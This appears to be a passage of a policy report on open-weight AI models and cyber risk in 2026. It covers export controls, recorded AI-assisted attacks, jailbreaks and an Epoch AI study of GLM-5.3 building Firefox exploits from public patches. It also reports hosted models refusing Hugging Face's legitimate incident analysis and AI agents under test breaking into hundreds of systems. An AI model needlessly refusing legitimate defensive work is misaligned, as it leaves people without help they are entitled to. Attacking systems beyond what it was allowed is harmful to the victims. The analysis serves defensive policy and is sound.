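According to the framework, a release "cannot be reversed" even if the developer later discovers that the model belongs in the red zone, so the response has to come from others. Hosting platforms can check users' identities and monitor how they use the model, and developers can share warnings and watch for altered copies on public sites, but these measures can at best slow misuse.

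### What the United States can order

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can act against a closed model. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

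The order worked because Anthropic controlled every copy of both models. It was also easy to reverse, and the models were available again by 1 July. On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to stop that release or withdraw the model afterwards.

The government's order did withhold a hacking ability that nobody could yet download. The withdrawn models included Mythos 5, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at hacking than even the earlier Mythos Preview. But only vetted organisations had access to Mythos 5, so the order also took it away from defenders, just as GLM-5.2 became available to attackers. A longer restriction would have used up more of the time that defenders had before GLM-5.3.

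Export controls are poorly suited to weights that are already public. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule to control the export of advanced model weights exempted published ones, and the department dropped the rule that May. In January 2025 it also added Z.AI to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to the company. Such restrictions can make training more expensive, but Z.AI still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

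American policy on domestic open-weight releases is unsettled. A 2024 US government report, cited by Toh and Jain, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. Zhang found that government bodies had recognised restrictions on open-weight releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but had no clear procedure for imposing them. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, which could reveal that a company had not tested a model properly.

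American politicians have little power over foreign developers, so some want to restrict those developers' American customers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

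These proposals would apply even to copies that organisations had already downloaded. A power company covered by the ban would have to stop using its copy of GLM-5.3, even though Z.AI could not switch it off. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, which is a good reason to decide before companies depend on them. The ban would protect these organisations from weaknesses in the models they run, but not from criminals who use the same weights to attack them.

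It could also deprive defenders of useful tools. The chairs would respond by promoting American open models, but Amazon's Ergo, the leading one in December, was much further behind the closed frontier at its release than Kimi K3.1 Pro had been at its own.

Better information would help the government decide which models to restrict. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish an assessment of each Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. He also argues for assessing each model's capabilities in absolute terms, because rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

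An assessment after three days would be much more useful to a company choosing a model than one after a month, which is how long CAISI took with GLM-5.2. But testers working to a three-day deadline would have little time to catch a mistake like the software settings that made GLM-5.3 look almost harmless in Japan's first test.

### China's authority over its own developers

China is the only country with direct authority over DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI, and it already has a gate for AI products. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a central registry of public-facing products. Remler reports that a developer must submit documentation and pass a security assessment before launching one. The rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that subverts state power.

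Remler considers this system more a tool of political control than a safety regime in the Western sense. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still be good at building cyberattacks. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also focus on services and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so uploading weights to a foreign hub does not by itself trigger them. But a developer that also runs a chatbot in China has to register the chatbot.

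Chinese guidance has begun to address open weights more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and they do not require developers to pass a dangerous-capability test before publishing weights. The registration system shows that Chinese regulators could impose such a requirement. It would bind the companies behind most leading open-weight models before release, when withholding the weights can still prevent their spread.

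## Recorded misuse and defensive use of open-weight models

Any test that China required now would come too late for the open-weight models already released. Both attackers and defenders used such models in 2026. The public record of attacks is short, though, and it rarely shows that the attacker needed downloadable weights.

| Attack | What investigators know about the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
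| Criminal exploit for a web administration tool, reported in May 2026 | A language model probably helped write it | Google and the vendor disclosed the flaw before the planned attacks |
| Campaign by a hacker in Zhuhai, China, May 2026 | DeepSeek's model, reached through DeepSeek's own API | The AI-run attacks failed, but manual ones succeeded |
| Intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, July 2026 | Open-source agent software; reports differ on whether the models were open too | The attackers stole data and compromised accounts |

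### A hacker who used DeepSeek without downloading it

The Zhuhai case is the best documented because Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the attacker's session logs. On 7 May the attacker gave a task to an agent that used DeepSeek's model to choose its actions. The agent was built with Hermes Agent, a free framework that lets a language model run commands and use tools. Unit 42 found no further human instructions in the session.

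The agent started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of them running a vulnerable version, but the attack depended on settings that the target didn't have. The agent then dropped Langflow, compared ten other product families and picked n8n, a popular program for automating office work. It downloaded a public exploit, probed about 40 Chinese systems and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed an upload form that worked without a login, and the agent found none.

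DeepSeek's model therefore contributed speed and persistence, but no new flaws or exploits. Unit 42 estimates that the model did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, which seems too high given that the search ended with about 40 systems. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) attributes the attack's failure to "ordinary configuration hygiene", so it might have succeeded against a target with looser settings.

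The hacker had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems hosting Marimo, a programming notebook. A closed model may have helped with these attacks. The hacker had given OpenAI's Codex full access to exploit-development folders that Unit 42 found matched the successful campaigns. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it could not confirm what Codex did, if anything. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

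A closed model could probably have done the agent's work, since it involved searching for targets and running public code. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had the fewest controls. This fits the Combating Terrorism Center's view that, within the limits of what a model can do, the critical variable is how readily it complies with requests. Another possible reason is convenience, since the hacker could reach DeepSeek directly from China but used a proxy for Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

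Either way, the hacker didn't need the weights. DeepSeek was running the model on its own computers, so it could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did. The case is better evidence about a permissive online service than about the danger of publishing weights.

### Attacks in which the model is unknown

The attack on Taiwan did more damage, but the models involved are harder to identify. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that suspected Chinese hackers used AI agents over four days at the start of July. The agents mapped 21 government systems and changed tactics when they got stuck. The attack later reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August without naming a state.

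CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that the hackers used open-source models. But the open-source components that Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* names are Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which are frameworks for running agents, not models. A free framework can use a model that somebody else hosts, as the Zhuhai case shows. "Open-source AI" in a news report may therefore refer to the software around the model, in which case the attack provides little evidence about the misuse of open-weight models.

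Google's researchers had even less evidence in May, when they linked a criminal group's exploit to AI. The exploit let an attacker who already had a user's password get past two-factor authentication. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that the code contained tutorial-style comments, a made-up severity score and unusually tidy Python. Google did not believe its Gemini model was involved. The group got further than the Zhuhai agent, since the vendor had not known about the flaw, but nobody has shown whether the group used an open-weight model, a closed one or several.

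Evidence that criminals are interested in particular open-weight models is clearer. Nine days after Z.AI published GLM-5.2, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. A security executive thought the model could help intruders find creative ways to move around a system they had broken into. The forum discussions don't show that anyone has succeeded in misusing the model.

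### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

In July, the same model helped Hugging Face investigate an intrusion by OpenAI models that were under test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives specific reasons for choosing it.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

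Refusals were thus the reason Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. It called privacy a "second benefit", since the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company's systems. A closed developer could prevent such refusals by approving security teams in advance, but a customer would still have to send it the data.

GLM-5.2 suited the job partly because its safeguards allow help with developing exploits, a weakness that CAISI had found. A model that reliably blocked such requests might have blocked Hugging Face's too. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

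Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise this story. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had caused a stir in the AI world. Still, the account is plausible, and it includes a detail that makes it less useful as promotion. The AI system that first flagged the intrusion did so before Hugging Face brought in GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs. Hugging Face also had the servers and expertise to run a large model, whereas few hospitals or small companies could have switched models during an attack.

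### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders also use open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities. Researchers at Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model they had tested that they would recommend to people who wanted a near-frontier model for security work. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find and combine flaws in Firefox. According to a passage quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the resulting website could take files from a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user visited it.

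That experiment is closer to a real attack than a benchmark that tests one part of a browser by itself. Lambert, who writes about open models, points out that a criminal would still have to set up such a site and get victims to visit it. A defender only needs to find the flaw to start fixing it.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much security has improved. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 with a closed model, and Z.AI's register listed 2,436, but noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that only 53 of Z.AI's had been disclosed by 18 August. It is normal to keep the rest secret while vendors prepare fixes, but this means outsiders cannot yet check most of them or tell how much of the work was done by the models rather than the security companies.

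### Why few recorded cases prove little

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer has a record of the requests and can connect them to an account. OpenAI found the account linked to the Zhuhai campaign this way. Unit 42 learned of the campaign because the agent, when asked to share files, mistakenly exposed the hacker's entire home directory to the internet, including passwords for AI services, target lists and logs of the agent's attacks. A more careful attacker running a model on a private computer would leave no log with the developer and might not expose their files either.

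Tse and colleagues list this loss of visibility as a risk in itself, because a developer cannot stop or trace abuse it cannot see. They add that hosted services can put watermarks or other labels on their models' output, but the user of a private copy can remove them. Investigators are left with clues such as the tidy code that Google noticed, which a criminal can quickly remove.

Even a victim with excellent records may not be able to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had the intruder's full action log, yet its disclosure said the attack could have come from a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither explanation was right, because the attack came from models that OpenAI was testing. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and three other American developers broke into hundreds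 of systems in the United States and Australia in 2026, including some run by governments. Anyone who finds traces of an AI agent now has to consider that a criminal may not have sent it.

Differences in detection can greatly distort counts of misuse. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open-weight models. If developers detect and report half of the closed-model attacks, and outsiders trace one in fifty of the others, the public will hear of 50 cases involving closed models and two involving open-weight models. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Scanning the internet for self-hosted models would not reveal them, because a scan finds only publicly reachable servers and does not show what people use them for.

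The same lack of knowledge means that no one can treat the scarcity of recorded cases as evidence of hidden attacks. Two known cases might be all there are, or they might be two out of a hundred.

If open-weight models had let criminals shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, people would have noticed the outages even without logs showing which models were used. The public record is therefore better evidence against the most alarming forecasts than about ordinary fraud and hacking.

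Lambert made an argument of this kind in autumn 2026, more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He cited the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

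By 30 October Lambert was less sure. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called Black October, had strained security teams. He largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures do not settle the matter, because each one shows that somebody found a flaw, and often that a fix is on the way, but not which model found it or whether criminals had already exploited it.

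His conclusion about April is weaker than his observation about September. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos Preview at building the hardest exploits, and Glasswing's members had been repairing software for 20 weeks when GLM-5.3's weights came out. A leak of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers the stronger model on the day defenders started.

### Predictions about the first major attack

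Clearer predictions would make such arguments easier to settle. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, makes nine predictions, which its authors consider falsifiable, about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI helps to bring about. Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. None of the attacks described above has a reported toll near either threshold. A theft for profit, such as October's from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, would not count whatever its size, because the predictions cover only terrorism.

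Casper predicts that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he counts 7,000 models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. For closed models, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer paper, interviewed former members of Boko Haram who said the group had begun using AI years earlier.

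The plans that government investigators obtained included bombings in American cities. A bombing planned with a chatbot could kill more than 50 people and still fall outside the Belfer predictions, which exclude conventional weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is right, AI could help terrorists in many small ways for years without producing an event that tests the Belfer predictions.

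Casper's prediction about the model would be wrong if the attackers had used a well-safeguarded closed model. But any closed model that helped with a major attack will look poorly safeguarded afterwards. To be testable, the prediction needs a standard for safeguards set in advance, such as the share of attack requests that a model refuses under known jailbreaks. Investigators would also have to identify the model, which Google could not do from the criminals' code, nor Hugging Face from 17,000 logged actions.

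## What evaluation after release can still accomplish

Defenders can learn little from attack records about what downloaded models can do, so they have to rely on tests. Testing a model after its release comes too late to affect that release, but the result may still be useful. In October 2026, Mozilla fixed a flaw that researchers had found in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, while testing GLM-5.3.

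### How GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into attacks

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw, the change appears in Firefox's public source code before users receive it. Security engineers call this delay the patch gap. Mozilla describes such changes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled attacker can sometimes reconstruct the flaw from the fix and use it against browsers that don't have the update yet.

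*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how a team at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work unaided. For each Firefox release, the team gave the model that version of the browser, simple tools and only the information that was public on release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users. GLM-5.3 then picked out the security fixes and chose which flaws to combine without further help, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026).

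The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and none of the companies hosting the model, including Z.AI, blocked them.

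Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose among them, so the results don't show that GLM-5.3 was better. But an attacker no longer needed access to a restricted model to build such an exploit.

The six successes are also not fully independent. Three of the releases were minor updates to the other three. On the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed an additional, unpublished flaw, and it found the same one in every attempt. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline environment, and a criminal would have to bear some similar costs.

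A similar effort against Google Chrome cost around $100,000 and produced no comparable attack. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

### How fast a fix has to reach users

After publishing a fix, a vendor now has to assume that an attacker could have a working exploit within two days, and perhaps within 12 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* had already recommended that defenders deploy patches faster.

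Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. If programmers publish fixes evenly through the week, the average fix waits three and a half days for the next update, and then users have to install it. Weekly updates therefore reduce the time attackers have but don't eliminate it. Browser makers can't release each fix immediately because they need several days to test an update before sending it to everyone.

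Vendors can also reduce what attackers learn from fixes. Ament and colleagues advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. This is harder for open-source projects, whose contributors normally work in public.

Cornelißen reports that the researchers were especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Keeping source code private gives such products limited protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build complete attacks from eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch AI did not test whether open-weight models can do the same.

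### Mozilla's response

Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, two days before the study came out. The researchers expected the fix to make similar attacks much harder but had not established whether one would still work. This is the clearest recorded case of testing a public open-weight model leading directly to a repair.

Mozilla's larger changes had other causes. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) dates the faster release cycle to September, before Epoch AI published anything about the attacks. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla had also resumed keeping certain tests private until a fix ships. Programmers use these tests to check that an old bug has not returned, but an attacker can use them to learn how the bug works.

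Mozilla had found its own signs that GLM-5.3 could turn some fixes into exploits for bugs that stronger models had discovered. It now plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. To take over Firefox, an attacker usually needs at least two flaws, one to run code in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox that isolates that part from the rest of the computer. Under the plan, an attacker studying recent fixes would learn about only one of the two flaws. Mozilla has not announced when it will start.

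Epoch AI's results suggest that staggering the fixes will help but won't be enough, because GLM-5.3 supplied a missing piece by itself. Mozilla has now fixed that piece, so the next attacker will have to find another in code that Mozilla has already searched with the best closed models.

### Buying time, and using it

In February, Mozilla began using leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find bugs. Mozilla has since released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov. It believes early access helped it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

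In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that the cost of matching any AI capability falls quickly after somebody first achieves it, and that keeping a dangerous one scarce for good would require very intrusive controls. She called the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wanted society to use that time to prepare.

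*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument. It distinguishes controlling an AI capability or its spread from adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage afterwards. In the Firefox case, Mozilla can avoid some attacks by keeping fixes private and defend against others with the sandbox, and a victim can limit the damage by changing stolen passwords. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models.

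On this view, the value of a restriction like Anthropic's on Mythos Preview depends entirely on what defenders accomplish while it lasts. Mozilla accomplished a good deal, but each fix it publishes also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, which they can use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Finding seven times as many flaws makes people safer only if they install the fixes before attackers exploit those hints.

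Defenders can use evaluation after release to estimate roughly how much time they have. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. A defender who applied that estimate to Mythos Preview, though it was not a forecast for that model, would have expected a comparable open-weight model between August and November. Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which had much of the same skill, in late August.

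There is less evidence that AISI's estimate led anyone to change a schedule. Mozilla, the best-documented example of a defender preparing, had already been searching for flaws for about five months when the estimate appeared.

### Biology leaves less room to adapt

The argument works best for software. A buffer of four to seven months would do much more to protect a browser than to protect a population from a new disease. One company can write a repair and send it to millions of computers within days, but even in an emergency a vaccine takes months to develop, test, manufacture and distribute, and a pathogen may spread in the meantime.

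Some preparation is still possible. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring DNA synthesis companies to check what customers order. This would make it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen, but only where suppliers comply. It would also help against threats that have nothing to do with AI, so governments don't need to wait for a model to fail a test before requiring it.

Biological risks are therefore the strongest reason to test before publishing weights, since a warning after release accomplishes less. Evaluators also have good reason to give such a warning privately, because attackers could use a precise account of what a model can do with pathogens to choose which model to download. A health agency might act on a private warning without the public hearing of it, so the lack of public examples in biology does not prove that these warnings are useless.

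### Checking developers' claims

Outsiders have often corrected a developer's account of its own model. CAISI, for example, corrected Z.AI's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability using its own private programming test. Outside tests can also support a developer's claims, as CAISI's did with the hacking scores Z.AI reported for GLM-5.3.

Corrections are the easiest use of evaluation after release because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the tests, and a correction is complete once the evaluator publishes it. The other uses require someone else to respond.

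### Buyers and hosting companies

A business choosing a model can use test results to compare how easily attackers hijack each one, and a hosting company can learn which requests its filters miss. Epoch AI did several days of work on a browser attack through commercial services without triggering any safeguard. Hosts can still monitor their own services, although nobody can monitor a private copy.

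There is little public evidence that such results have changed decisions. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek became part of a debate in Congress about banning DeepSeek's models from government devices, but that doesn't show that any buyer chose differently. No host appears to have announced new checks in response to Epoch AI's study. Companies rarely explain why they rejected a supplier, so some such decisions may have gone unreported.

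### Baselines for the next release

Tests of public models provide the baseline for the next estimate of marginal risk. OpenAI used DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models as baselines when it assessed gpt-oss, and UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2. However, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

An inaccurate baseline distorts the next release decision. In Japan's first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench because of the software around it, and 8.34 after the testers changed the settings. If another developer had used the lower score as its baseline, a new model that scored 8 could have seemed much more dangerous than what was already available, even though it offered attackers nothing new. A baseline that is too high makes a risky release look harmless.

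Evaluators should also keep the old baselines, so that they can see how much the danger has grown over several releases.

### Influence on the developer's next model

Z.AI handled GLM-5.3 differently from GLM-5.2. It published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI then reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits. Four weeks later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 with scores on ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI had used, and held back the weights while it worked on safeguards.

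CAISI's report may have contributed to this, but the timing doesn't prove it. Z.AI gave the new model's hacking ability as its reason, and GLM-5.3's scores would have been alarming even if nobody had tested GLM-5.2. Any effect the report had was more on disclosure and timing than on protection, since Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

Firmer evidence comes from DeepSeek, which added safety tests to its R1 paper because *Nature*'s reviewers asked for more information. The reviewers had leverage that most evaluators lack, because DeepSeek wanted to publish in a leading journal.

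### How quickly the results arrive

The table counts days from the release of a model's weights, except for Kimi K3.

| Model | Evaluator | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CAISI | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 7 after launch, 4 before the weights were due |
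| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | Ament and colleagues | 65 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 66 |

CAISI has become much faster since its first report, but three weeks is still a long time when an attack can take two days to build. Results also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3's weights were due ten days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. The studies of GLM-5.3 from Epoch AI and the Japanese institute appeared less than a week before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Ament and colleagues thought might be better at this kind of work.

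Speed can conflict with thoroughness. Epoch AI needed 65 days and a large budget, but it found a specific flaw that Mozilla could fix. AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability. Evaluators could publish a quick result with clear warnings about its limits, then repeat the tests as people build better software around the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest whenever a model's tools or training change materially. After release, other people make many of these changes, and nobody is responsible for retesting.

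Evaluators should also test the modified copies in circulation, which CAISI did not do for GLM-5.2. Before release, a developer has to guess how others will modify its model, but after release an evaluator can download and test the most popular uncensored copies.

Finally, the result has to reach someone responsible for acting on it. Epoch AI could report the flaw it found to Mozilla, which has a team for fixing such flaws. No one had the same role for the broader finding that a free model could now exploit published fixes. That finding concerned every company that makes software, including router manufacturers that may take months to send an update. Companies can currently read the study and do nothing, but governments could require the makers of critical products to say within a fixed time how they will respond to such a finding.

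### What a later test cannot undo

Mozilla's repair fixed one flaw in Firefox but left GLM-5.3 as capable as before. Anyone who has the weights can look for the next flaw, using each new fix as a starting point. If an evaluation had shown GLM-5.3 to be far more dangerous than expected, Z.AI could have taken down its download page and hosting companies could have stopped offering the model, but neither could have recalled the existing copies. Z.AI could also publish a version with stronger refusals, but people who wanted help with an attack would have no reason to install it.
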